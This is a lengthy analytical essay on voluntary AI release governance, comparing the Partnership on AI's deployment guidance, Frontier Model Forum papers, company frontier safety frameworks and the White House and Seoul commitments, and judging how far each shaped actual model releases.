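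## The Partnership on AI's guidance on deploying models

In June 2022 Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs, which all sold access to language models over the internet, published a short joint statement on how to deploy such models responsibly. No inspector, insurer or regulator enforced it. To prevent misuse, the companies recommended that developers publish usage guidelines and enforce them, for example with rate limits, content filters, monitoring and approval of customers' applications. To reduce accidental harm, they recommended that developers evaluate their models thoroughly, look for bias in the training text, train with human feedback and document known weaknesses. They also recommended that developers hire diverse teams, share what they learn about safety and treat the workers who label data with respect.

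OpenAI already did most of this. It had reviewed customers' applications since it first sold access in 2020, and it offered them a content filter. In January 2022 it made models trained on human feedback its default, and in March it published what it had learned about misuse. Cohere and AI21 Labs also sold hosted access under terms of use, though they said less publicly about how they enforced those terms.

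The item on workers may have been more demanding. TIME reported in January 2023 that Kenyan workers had earned less than $2 an hour labelling disturbing text for OpenAI through a contractor. The contractor had ended that work a few months before the statement appeared.

In March 2023 OpenAI stopped reviewing applications before launch, saying that better automated monitoring had made this possible. The change did not breach the statement, which offered approval of applications as one of several measures a developer might use. The statement did not start this practice, which ended less than a year after the statement was published.

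### Who wrote the 2023 guidance

The Partnership on AI published a much longer text on 24 October 2023, a week before Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety. In its announcement, Partnership on AI (2023) described the text as the first comprehensive guidance for model providers, the organisations that train foundation models, which are large models that others can build products on.

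The Partnership's committee on safety-critical AI began discussing the subject in 2022. Drafting started in April 2023 with a workshop that IBM co-hosted, and people from more than 40 institutions took part. Madhulika Srikumar of the Partnership's staff led the work with a group of 15 named members. Eight of the 15 worked for Anthropic, Apple, Google, Google DeepMind, IBM, Meta, Microsoft or OpenAI. Five came from research institutes and policy organisations, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI, and two from the Partnership. Meta's vice president for AI research, who was vice-chair of the Partnership's board, publicly endorsed the guidance, as did Microsoft's chief scientific officer.

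None of these companies promised to follow the guidance, which carries a notice that it does not represent the views of the individuals or organisations that contributed.

### How the guidance sorts models

*PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, from the Partnership on AI, bases its advice on how capable a model is and how the developer releases it. It divides capability into three tiers. The lowest covers specialised models, such as music generators. The middle tier, called Advanced, covers chatbots, image generators and scientific models. The top tier covers "paradigm-shifting or frontier" models, which go well beyond the current state of the art.

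A developer then picks one of four types of release. Open access means publishing the model's weights, so anyone can run and alter the model. Restricted access means customers use the model on servers the developer controls. Closed development limits access to staff and a few outside testers. The fourth type is research release. The guidance's website produces a list of practices for the chosen combination, divided into a suggested minimum and further recommendations. Partnership on AI writes that the guidelines establish a "normative baseline", so it wanted people to judge developers by them.

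There are 22 guidelines in total, and only a frontier model under restricted access is subject to all of them.

### A frontier model under restricted release

The guidance says a developer planning such a model should write a "pre-systems card" before research begins, setting out the intended training data, the tests it will run and the team responsible. The developer should also forecast what the model will be able to do, start with a smaller version and test for risks as it scales up. Further recommendations include a written safety case, which argues that the model is safe enough to develop, and a review of the pre-systems card by independent experts.

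Once the model is built, staff from several disciplines evaluate it. Outside researchers also test it, and the developer should give them enough access, computing power and time before deployment. Independent experts try to make it misbehave, and third parties audit it. The developer should then change its release plans based on these findings, and test the model in a limited, experimental setting before considering full deployment.

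At launch, the developer publishes the test results and a "key ingredient list", which can include the model's size, architecture, computing power and approach to training data. It restricts access through application approval, identity checks, rate limits and content filters. Several of these measures come almost unchanged from the 2022 statement, including application approval, which OpenAI had dropped seven months earlier. After launch, the developer monitors use, reports serious incidents and follows written criteria for restricting, suspending or retiring the model.

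Other guidelines apply throughout. Workers who label data should earn more than the local living wage and be able to opt out of tasks. The developer should assess the model's effects on human rights, report its environmental impact and disclose any severe risks to jobs.

A developer that followed all of this would probably release later than one that didn't, because outside testing and a trial deployment take time. But the guidance sets no level of risk at which a developer must stop a release, and instead asks the developer to write its own rules for when not to release a model. The chemical industry's codes had the same weakness.

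### The checklists of November 2024

After public comment, the Partnership turned three of the combinations into checklists: one for frontier models under restricted release, one for frontier models that a company uses only inside its own products, and one for open models in the Advanced tier. Its post *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines* recommended this approach to the European officials then preparing a code of practice.

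Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* repeats the 2023 practices almost word for word. One change is in the definition of a frontier model. In 2023, a developer had to consider whether any one of four criteria applied, such as a large advance in capability or the power to act directly in the real world. Under the 2024 version, a model could count as frontier if it meets "at least some" of them. The old wording had been hard to apply, because it listed ChatGPT as an Advanced model even though ChatGPT could by then browse the web and run code.

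The checklist for open models changed more. Commenters pointed out that responsibility extends beyond the original developer, so Partnership on AI divided it among those who train a model, adapt it, host it and build applications with it. Much of the text describes what these groups "can" do and then why those steps may not work. For example, a licence that forbids harmful uses is hard to enforce and may drive users to less careful alternatives. The open-model checklist is more candid than the frontier one, but it gives critics less that they can hold developers to.

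### Publishing the weights of a highly capable model

The guidance could have had the most effect on open release, because a developer can't undo one. A company that hosts its own model can add a filter or withdraw the model if it discovers a problem, but copies of published weights remain in use whatever the company decides later.

In 2023, the Partnership recommended that developers of frontier models initially lean towards staged rollouts and restricted access. It said open release might become acceptable over time if developers could demonstrate adequate safeguards. This is the guidance's most direct advice on a release decision, but it is very short and includes no checklist of practices for developers who want to openly release a frontier model anyway.

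In July 2024 Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model at the time, and called it the first frontier-level open-source AI model. Training it took almost 50 times as much computing power as training the largest version of Llama 2, and Meta reported that it performed about as well as the leading closed models. Meta released the weights on the day it launched the model, without a public period of restricted access beforehand.

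Meta's open release of Llama 3.1 probably did not depart from the Partnership's advice to begin with restricted access, although it appears to. That advice does not apply to the Advanced tier, where the 2023 guidance had placed GPT-4, Claude and Llama. The Partnership defines the higher tier relative to the state of the art, and Llama 3.1 had caught up with its best rivals without clearly passing them. The checklist for open Advanced models, published four months after Meta's release, includes Llama 3 among its examples. Someone could still argue for the higher tier, given Meta's own description of the model and the Partnership's instruction to choose the higher tier when in doubt. But a developer that wanted to publish could easily defend the lower one.

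The definition therefore exempts any developer that is slightly behind. A reasonable argument for this is that a new model adds less danger if people can already get the same help from another one. But the other models were mostly closed, so their developers could still filter requests and ban users. A model that can help someone make a weapon is also just as useful for that purpose even if a rival's hosted model could do the same. A definition based on dangerous abilities, like those in company safety frameworks, would avoid this problem.

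Meta followed many of the practices for open models. It tested whether Llama 3.1 helped volunteers plan chemical or biological attacks, and reported no significant advantage over using the internet alone. It also published a use policy and an updated version of Llama Guard, a model that developers can use to filter harmful requests and outputs. But in July 2023, before the guidance existed, Meta had already released Llama 2 with a use policy, a guide for developers and an account of tests in which more than 350 people tried to make the model misbehave. In its 2024 checklist, the Partnership used Purple Llama, the Meta project that includes Llama Guard, as an example of safety tools for developers.

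In July 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source because superintelligence would raise new safety concerns.

### The Partnership's follow-up studies

In 2023 the Partnership promised to report publicly each year, with case examples or analysis, on how the guidance worked in practice. It has since published two progress reports, both about what developers disclose after a model is in use. These reports can show whether developers adopted some of the 22 guidelines, but not whether anyone tested a model for longer or held back its release.

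*Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, the earlier report, by Pratt and Tanjaya, appeared in 2025. They used working-group sessions and a workshop to settle on four practices: sharing information on usage, supporting research on effects on society, reporting incidents and policy violations, and sharing user feedback. They divided these into 18 smaller processes, such as publishing usage statistics by country or industry, and looked for public evidence that developers carried them out. Partnership on AI says the report includes more than 70 examples.

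Pratt and Tanjaya found that developers collected a lot of information but generally did not share it. Companies that host their own models, for instance, monitored them for abuse but seldom published even a summary of what they found. Anthropic's reports on how people use its models were an early exception. The obstacles included the lack of an agreed format and the fear that disclosure would expose trade secrets or lead to legal trouble. Pratt and Tanjaya recommend that policymakers consider making disclosure compulsory where companies' incentives conflict with the public interest.

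The second report, Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), covers 13 developers and draws on more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports. Smith (2026), in *Report on foundation model impacts released*, lists the developers: Alibaba, the Allen Institute for AI, Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, IBM, Meta, Mistral, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. Pratt and Tanjaya kept the four practices and divided them into 19 processes. For each practice, they rated the progress of the leading developers separately from that of the rest.

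| Practice | Progress by leaders | Progress by the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing usage information | Significant | Limited or moderate |
| Supporting research on effects on society | Moderate | Moderate |
| Reporting incidents and policy violations | Moderate | Limited |
| Sharing user feedback | Moderate | Moderate |

In its summary, the Partnership rates the rest of the field on usage information as limited in one table and moderate in another, so the correct rating is uncertain. Overall, it finds that a few organisations are working out what to share and how, while the others often lag. The public now knows more about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but still can't tell how common serious incidents and most kinds of misuse are. Developers report environmental impact in ways that are hard to compare and have published no research on the abuse of data workers, although the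 2023 guidance covered both subjects.

The ratings partly build in a gap between leaders and the rest, since they define leaders as the developers doing most. Six of the 13 had employees in the group that drafted the guidance, but the summary gives no scores for individual companies, so readers can't tell whether those six improved more than the others. Any improvement could also have causes other than the guidance, such as new laws and customers' demands.

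### Whether outside members made it stricter

People who favour multistakeholder bodies expect charities and academics to push for things that companies would leave out. A comparison with the 2022 statement supports them. The companies had asked for respect towards data workers in that statement, whereas the Partnership asked for a living wage for them. The Partnership also added human rights assessments, environmental reporting and disclosure of risks to jobs. Some of these additions may have been made because ChatGPT had turned AI into a political issue in the meantime, and because a longer document has room for more subjects. Still, it is hard to see why eight company employees would have added all of these requests on their own.

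The opposing view is that the need for companies' consent weakens such texts. In the guidance, this shows more in the wording than in the choice of subjects. Developers should submit plans to regulators "where required" and publish a list that "can include" a model's size. No one checks whether they have done either. The digital-rights group Access Now gave a related reason for resigning from the Partnership in 2020, saying that membership had not changed the attitudes of the companies involved.

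Both views seem partly right. The companies didn't have to sign the guidance, so outside members could fill it with demanding requests with little consequence for anyone. If the companies had had to commit to each item, they would have had a much stronger reason to resist the living wage or the key ingredient list. The result might have been a shorter text that they actually followed.

### Applying the five tests

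The timing suggests the guidance mostly codified what leading developers already did before a release. OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts test GPT-4 before launching it in March 2023, and published a system card with the results. A member of the American Civil Liberties Union on the Partnership's committee welcomed the guidance as an effort to "codify best practices".

The guidance was stricter than existing practice in some places, most clearly in its key ingredient list. OpenAI had refused to disclose GPT-4's size, architecture or training compute, citing competition as well as safety. The guidance allows exceptions for information that could cause harm, but not for commercial secrets. OpenAI, which had an employee in the working group, continued to withhold these details for later flagship models such as GPT-5. More broadly, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records that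 transparency about foundation models declined in 2025 after improving the year before.

No developer is known to have delayed or narrowed a release to follow the guidance. Its requests for disclosure had little effect, perhaps partly because it brought no pressure from customers or regulators. Interviews in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) suggest that companies often give such disclosures low priority unless customers or regulators make them worthwhile.

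Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), which covers 13 developers, allows a rough comparison between companies that helped draft the Partnership's guidance and those that did not. Some developers wrote a transparency report on their main model for the assessment, and researchers prepared reports for the others. Four of the five contributors submitted a report (Anthropic did not), compared with three of the other eight developers. Contributors were more likely to submit one, as expected, but the sample is tiny and doesn't measure what each company did before 2023. Companies that send staff to drafting meetings may simply be more likely to answer researchers' requests.

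Meta's model card for Llama 3 mentions the Partnership as one of several consortia in which the company is active, but does not connect the guidance to any choice about the release. Other developers' release documents may cite the guidance, as nobody appears to have searched them systematically. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) compares developers using its own criteria, which suggests that the Partnership's guidance has not become the usual baseline even among academics who study disclosure.

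## The Frontier Model Forum and company safety frameworks

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023, while the Partnership on AI was still drafting its guidance. Only companies that develop and deploy frontier models could join. In the announcement, the four companies promised to identify best practices, support safety research and share information about risks with one another and with governments. They also planned an advisory board of people from diverse backgrounds.

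Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum in May 2024. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists a board with one representative from each of the six companies, but no advisory board. The Forum's operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025.

The Forum has the American tax status of a business league, which is usual for trade associations. When the Forum began, Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members...*, expected it to try to shape new regulation. The Forum says it does not lobby, but its publications list includes comments on NIST drafts and a response to the US government's request for ideas on its AI Action Plan.

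The Frontier Model Forum's admission terms are the closest it comes to a rule about releases. According to its *Membership* page, a company must publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing risks, show that its safety reviews may lead it to delay or suspend a deployment, and support the Forum financially for at least three years. A company could meet these terms without ever having delayed a deployment, and the page describes no procedure for checking on members after they join. The terms therefore mostly select companies that already have a review process.

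### Company frameworks came before the Forum's papers

The Forum's main work on release decisions concerns frontier safety frameworks. It began publishing papers about ten months after Anthropic published the earliest framework.

| Date | Companies | Forum |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | | Four companies announce the Forum |
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy | |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes a beta version of its Preparedness Framework | |
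| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework | Amazon and Meta join |
| Summer 2024 | | Briefs on security and on evaluating models |
| Late 2024 | | Briefs on the components of frameworks and on biological evaluations |
| Early 2025 | Amazon, Meta and Microsoft publish frameworks | Brief on thresholds |
| April 2025 | OpenAI publishes its second version | Report on assessing capabilities |
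| May 2025 | | Brief on biological thresholds |
| June 2025 | | Report on risk categories and thresholds |

The Forum gives the same order in its June 2025 report, where it traces the frameworks to Anthropic, OpenAI and METR, which published an introduction to the idea in 2023. In the annual report, the Forum claims "a key role in pioneering frontier AI frameworks". That can be true only of the frameworks' later refinement and spread, unless the founders worked out the idea together while setting up the Forum. Nothing public suggests that they did, and Anthropic's policy appeared just two months after the Forum was announced.

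The Forum usually describes its papers more modestly. Its *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* says the series will "document those best practices across the member firms". The Forum gathered these practices through interviews and workshops with the members' safety experts. It calls its June 2025 report "a survey of common risk taxonomies and thresholds".

The Forum's advice on evaluations is sensible, and much of it was familiar. OpenAI, for example, had brought in outside experts to attack GPT-4 more than a year before. The Forum advises developers to consult experts in the relevant danger and to test the finished product as well as the model inside it. They should ask the same question in several ways, because small changes in wording can alter the score, and test both ordinary use and deliberate attacks. The Forum also suggests publishing some test questions and hiding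 the rest, so that the answers don't leak into the training data of later models.

The Forum could more plausibly have influenced Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, which published their frameworks after its brief on components. But all three had promised at the Seoul summit to publish one, and companies outside the Forum published theirs in the same period. By April 2025 the Forum counted twelve published frameworks, half from non-members. The Seoul promise explains why so many appeared at once, but the Forum may still have helped Amazon, Meta and Microsoft decide what to put in theirs.

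### A common threshold for biological weapons

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) gives a common wording of the threshold for biological weapons next to each member's own, so they can be compared directly. In the common wording, a model reaches the threshold if, compared with other available resources, it can significantly help people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat. The Forum says the members' thresholds are typically slight variations on this.

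| Text | Whom the model would help | What its help is measured against |
|---|---|---|
| Forum | People with limited scientific expertise | Other available resources |
| Amazon | Someone who is not an expert in the subject | Other public research or tools |
| Anthropic | People with a basic scientific education | Online resources as of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | Someone with few resources | Not specified in the threshold |
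| Meta | Small groups of low or moderate skill | Existing tools, including other frontier models |
| Microsoft | Low-skilled people at its Critical level | Currently available tools and information |
| OpenAI | Novices with basic relevant training | Tools available in 2021 |

Earlier versions of the frameworks already contained this idea. Under OpenAI's December 2023 framework, a model reached the High level if its help would let anyone with basic training in a relevant field create such a threat. Google DeepMind's May 2024 framework had a level for models that significantly enable non-experts to develop known biological threats.

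The Forum's version is less strict than several of these texts. Anthropic and OpenAI compare a model with the tools available in a fixed year. Under the Forum's wording, a company could compare it with whatever is available at the time. Each new model might then add only a little to what people can already do, even as the absolute danger grows. In the brief, the Forum acknowledges this problem but suggests that a fixed year may be too inflexible, and it leaves the choice open.

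The common threshold also doesn't cover models that would help only experts. Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have further levels for models that would help trained scientists or state programmes make more dangerous weapons, but the Forum found full consensus only on models that would help low-skilled people. Crossing the common threshold has a weaker consequence than crossing Amazon's. Amazon's framework commits the company not to deploy a model over its threshold without appropriate safeguards, while the Forum says the common threshold should mainly inform decisions about further assessment or safeguards.

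The Forum's definition is in one respect broader than the thresholds set by Amazon and Google DeepMind. Amazon's threshold applies when a model would let a non-expert "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon. A model that could help someone obtain a pathogen, but not spread it, might meet the Forum's definition but not Amazon's threshold. Google DeepMind's threshold in early 2025 likewise required a substantial increase in the ability to cause mass casualties, which the Forum's definition does not mention. If the two companies had adopted the Forum's wording, they might have had to act sooner.

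There is little sign that members changed their thresholds to match. When METR quoted the companies' frameworks again in December 2025, seven months after the brief, the relevant passages from Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had not changed. Anthropic's threshold now covered help to create or obtain weapons *and* deploy them. The version in the Forum's appendix had "or" instead of "and", so the new threshold was slightly narrower than the Forum's. Google DeepMind had rewritten its threshold, but in a different direction. It was now based on how much additional harm to expect if people with low to medium resources used the model, compared with a world without generative AI.

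The brief may have been more useful on evidence. It recommends that companies use several kinds of test and examine five abilities: generating ideas for a threat, helping to acquire materials, helping to design a weapon, helping to release it, and doing biological research autonomously. A company that had tested only a model's textbook knowledge would learn from the brief that this was not enough. But the Forum says it is still unclear what combination of evidence proves that a model has crossed a risk threshold.

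### What the twelve frameworks have in common

METR's December 2025 comparison covers twelve frameworks, six from Forum members and six from other companies (Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA and xAI). For each of nine elements, METR named the companies whose frameworks contained it, so its counts can be split by Forum membership.

| Element | Members (of 6) | Non-members (of 6) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
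| Capability thresholds | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Security for model weights | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Safeguards on deployment | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Efforts to bring out a model's full abilities in tests | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Accountability | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Updating the policy | 6 | 6 | 12 |

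The safety frameworks of Frontier Model Forum members contain a total of 53 of a possible 54 elements, and the other frameworks contain a total of 36. The only gap among members is that Amazon's framework doesn't set conditions for halting development.

These counts are a poor measure of how strong the commitments are. METR gives Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI the same mark for commitments to halt deployment, though their promises would work very differently at a launch. METR quotes Microsoft's promise to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce. It also quotes OpenAI's rule that company leadership makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. xAI will deploy a model only if the model answers fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry.

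*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the same twelve companies in more detail. The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, scored each framework from 0 to 100 per cent on each of 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave fewer points for "we may consider" than for "we will".

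Overall scores ranged from 34 per cent for Anthropic to 8 per cent for Cohere, with a median of 18 per cent. No company reached 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no stated method for measuring them. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

Forum members averaged 24 per cent and non-members 14. Much of that lead comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which scored 34 and 33 per cent and had written their original frameworks before the Forum published anything. The other four members averaged 19 per cent. G42, an Emirati company outside the Forum, scored higher than all four, at 24 per cent, though SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework. On risk governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them, Google DeepMind and Meta scored below four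 of the six non-members.

Stelling and colleagues scored only the companies' written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. They also checked whether a process existed but could not judge its quality, so a company with a threshold set far too high might still score well. The benchmark is deliberately ambitious, and a low score partly reflects how new the field is. The comparison is more useful for showing how much the companies differ than for judging whether a score of 18 per cent is dangerous.

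### Why similar frameworks don't prove the Forum's influence

Frameworks could have converged without the Forum. Companies that wrote theirs later could copy from Anthropic's and OpenAI's, and METR had published its own account of what a framework should contain. The Seoul summit gave a large group of companies the same task of writing one. By the end of 2025, the European code of practice and California's SB 53 also called for thresholds and safeguards. Companies worried about the same weapons would probably write somewhat similar rules even if they never spoke.

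Better evidence of the Forum's influence would be a detail that members adopted together, that outsiders lacked, and that appeared after the Forum began working on it. The closest example in METR's comparison is trying to bring out a model's full abilities in tests, for instance by removing its tendency to refuse. All six members' frameworks include this, but G42's is the only other one that does. The members' staff had been discussing evaluations in the Forum's workshops since at least 2024, so they may have learned the practice there. But the Forum's full report on assessing capabilities came out in April 2025, after most of its members had published their frameworks. The members also include the companies with the largest evaluation teams, which might have seen the need for it on their own.

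The wide spread in the SaferAI scores suggests that the Forum's influence is limited. Its members' frameworks now share most of their headings, but their scores for the strength and detail of their commitments range from 18 to 34 per cent. If the Forum had pulled its weaker members towards the stronger ones, the gap ought to be smaller. The gap may have been larger before, but SaferAI's earlier ratings can't be compared directly with the newer ones, because they drew on all the companies' public documents rather than the frameworks alone.

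### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Several frameworks let a company relax its safeguards if its rivals are less careful. Suppose OpenAI requires identity checks for a model that could help someone make a weapon, and a rival then releases an equally capable model without any. An attacker can use the rival's model, so OpenAI's checks prevent less harm but still inconvenience its customers. OpenAI's 2025 provision lets it reduce its requirements in such a case, within the limits described earlier.

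The Frontier Model Forum found similar clauses elsewhere in 2025. Google wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, because some safeguards have much less value to society if only one company uses them. Anthropic could reconsider its required safeguards if another developer reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous capability without equivalent measures. In that case, it promised to remain more conservative than the other developer and to press for government action.

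Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause if safeguards were not ready. That pledge had treated rivals' behaviour only as grounds for an exception, but the new policy made a rival's position part of the main rule. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

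These companies' frameworks can be read as using competitors' practices as the real baseline. The clauses for lowering safeguards support this reading, as does a passage quoted by METR, which says Google DeepMind may treat its security as adequate if it matches or exceeds that of other models with similar capabilities. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft measure a model's danger by what it adds to existing tools, which can include rivals' models. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers might commit to standards "as stringent as the current ecosystem baseline" and share enough information for others to know what that baseline is. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could let the whole industry weaken its standards over time.

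This weakening could happen even if every company obeyed its own clause. Suppose safeguards are scored from 0 to 10, and two careful companies score 9 and 8. A third company then releases an equally capable model with safeguards that score 4. Both careful companies could lower their scores to 5 and still be more protective than the third. The least careful developer with a comparable model would then set the baseline, and that developer might not belong to the Forum. Alibaba and DeepSeek, for example, had published no frameworks when SaferAI made its assessment.

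Measuring only the risk each model adds can cause a similar decline, which the Forum calls "risk creep". If a company may release any model that adds less than 5 units of risk, five companies that each add 4 will together add 20 without breaking their rules.

The opposing view is that these clauses are meant for emergencies. OpenAI's ordinary requirements apply until a rival releases a dangerous system, and even then its provision requires stronger safeguards than the rival's. OpenAI also has to show that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, which would rule out many reductions in the example above. In 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra under its own requirements, which is hard to explain if it aims only to match its competitors.

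Caution can also be more credible when it is conditional. In the earlier example of two developers, A loses if it alone tests, and its delay does not stop B's release. A has less reason to break a promise to wait as long as B waits than a promise to wait whatever B does. Anthropic could make the same argument for its 2026 policy. A pause holds back the most dangerous model in the world if Anthropic is far ahead, but may change little except which company leads if it is level with two rivals.

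The clauses seem to show only how far a company is willing to diverge from its competitors once caution puts it at a disadvantage, which is a narrower claim than that competitors set the baseline. In calmer periods the company's own policy still applies, and it may be much stricter than the least careful rival's practice. But a shared standard would be most useful for release decisions made under pressure, and in those cases Anthropic's revised policy makes restraint depend on the company's position in the race. The Forum cannot change that by itself as long as a serious competitor stays outside it.

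### The Forum's case for agreeing on terms first

The Frontier Model Forum argues that companies need common terms and methods before anyone can hold them to common rules. It writes that harmonised practice would set consistent expectations of what counts as adequate and let outsiders compare different companies' assurances. It makes the same argument for its jailbreak scale in *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*.

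In their biological thresholds, all members of the Frontier Model Forum describe the help a model would have to provide with a word such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the Forum admits that companies still have to judge what the word means. A strict rule written in those words would be easy to evade. If a model raised a novice's chance of success from 5 to 10 per cent, one company could call the help insignificant while another stopped a release over the same result. Agreeing on a method of measurement would make a later rule much harder to evade.

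Information-sharing could help companies trust one another. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to tell each other about attackers, dangerous capabilities and weaknesses in their models. A developer that hears early about a new way to defeat safeguards can fix its own model before release. Sharing could also make the rival clauses safer, since a company that knows its rival's protections is less likely to relax its own by mistake. But the three categories the Forum lists for the agreement do not expressly include safeguards or launch plans, which a company would most need to know about.

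The weakness in the Forum's argument is that companies could adopt many stricter rules without waiting for better science. SaferAI's figure of 54 per cent comes entirely from commitments that at least one company has already made. The widest gap is in governance, where the median company scored 20 per cent and the best existing practices together would score 75. A company can appoint an executive responsible for risk, or give its internal auditors a role, without first agreeing on what "significant" help with a weapon means. Yet seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit. The Forum's four technical reports of 2025 covered capability tests, thresholds, safeguards and outside assessment, but none was mainly about who inside a company should be able to stop a release.

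A trade forum may also have good reasons to avoid that subject, since at least one member would have to accept a rule it currently fails. Describing what members have in common is much easier, especially for a forum with a small staff and a budget of a few million dollars.

### The five tests applied to the Forum

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks before the Forum published its papers on the subject. The Forum could have influenced Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, which published theirs later, but the Seoul promise is a strong alternative explanation. Drafts from before and after the Forum's workshops would be better evidence of its influence on those three companies than publication dates.

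The biological brief mostly fails the test of strictness. Its threshold is broader than Amazon's and Google DeepMind's in places, but the Forum presented it as an emerging consensus and did not ask either company to change. The admission terms are stricter because a company must have a review process that can delay a release. They could have had an effect if a company created such a process to join, but no member is known to have done so.

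No developer has said that it delayed or restricted a release to follow one of the Forum's papers, and the papers contain few requirements that a release could fail. The companies' own thresholds have affected releases. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, ten days after the Forum's biological brief, and added stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic was applying its own policy, which had contained such a threshold before the brief appeared. The Forum's papers describe this practice, but there is no reason to think Anthropic would have acted differently without them.

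Forum members do better than non-members in METR's and SaferAI's comparisons and in scores for keeping the White House pledges. But the Forum admits companies partly for their safety record, and the two highest scorers were among its founders. Without comparable scores from before 2023, no one can say whether members improved faster.

The evidence from stated reasons is slightly better. In its framework, as METR quotes it, Microsoft states a general intention, not specific to any model, to contribute to best practices through organisations such as the Forum and apply the best methods for reducing risk. The AI Safety Fund provides a more concrete link. The Forum's founders and several philanthropies paid for this $12 million research fund, which the Forum now manages. The fund supported the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical problems in virus research. Anthropic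 reported results on this test in its system card for Claude 4, so work that the Forum supported became part of the evidence for a release.

Outside groups that assess the companies' safety frameworks have not used the Forum's papers as their standard. SaferAI took its criteria from older high-risk industries, and METR compared the frameworks with the European code of practice and SB 53.

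## The White House and Seoul pledges, and releases that fell short of them

Governments also brought AI companies together to sign voluntary commitments. The White House announced the first set on 21 July 2023, five days before four of the signatories announced the Frontier Model Forum. Britain and South Korea gathered a second set at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Without penalties, both sets were as weak as the Forum's papers. But each had a public list of signatories, and the Seoul text had a deadline, so outsiders could more easily check whether companies had kept their word.

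### The White House commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House's voluntary commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies followed in September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023), and Apple signed in July 2024.

The July text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments. Companies promised to:

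1. red-team their models, which means attacking them deliberately to find dangers, using both staff and outside experts;
2. share information about risks with governments and one another;
3. protect the weights of unreleased models from thieves and disloyal employees;
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. help users tell whether sound or pictures came from AI;
6. publish reports on what their models can do, where they fail and how they should be used;
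7. research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. develop AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The commitments on red-teaming and public reports matter most for release decisions. The red-teaming commitment applies to all major public releases within scope. The reports should include safety evaluations and the results of the adversarial tests a company used to judge whether the model was fit to deploy. But the commitments don't specify how much testing is enough or what result should stop a release.

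Much of this was already normal for the leading signatories, as OpenAI's launch of GPT-4 had shown. In the commitment on sharing information, the companies also promised to establish or join a forum for developing shared standards. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum five days later, so they were probably already planning it when they made this promise.

### Which models the pledges cover

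The White House commitments of July 2023 that concerned particular models covered only those more powerful overall than the "current industry frontier", which the text said included GPT-4 and Claude 2. *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, concluded that the commitments would apply only to the next generation of models. A company slightly behind its rivals could therefore release its best model yet without having to red-team it or report on it.

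The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), instead covers any model more powerful than the signatory's own most advanced one. This suited the new signatories, since several of them had nothing close to GPT-4 and the July wording would have committed them to almost nothing. The Seoul text covers general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones.

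Suppose the industry's best model scores 100 on some ability scale and a smaller signatory's best scores 70. If "current" means at the time of release, the three texts cover different launches.

| New release | July 2023 | September 2023 | Seoul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller company's model scores 80 | No | Yes | No |
| Smaller company's model scores 100 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Smaller company's model scores 110 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
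| Leading company's cheaper model scores 90 | No | No | No |

The July text could also mean the frontier as it stood in July 2023. Nearly every flagship model today would then be covered.

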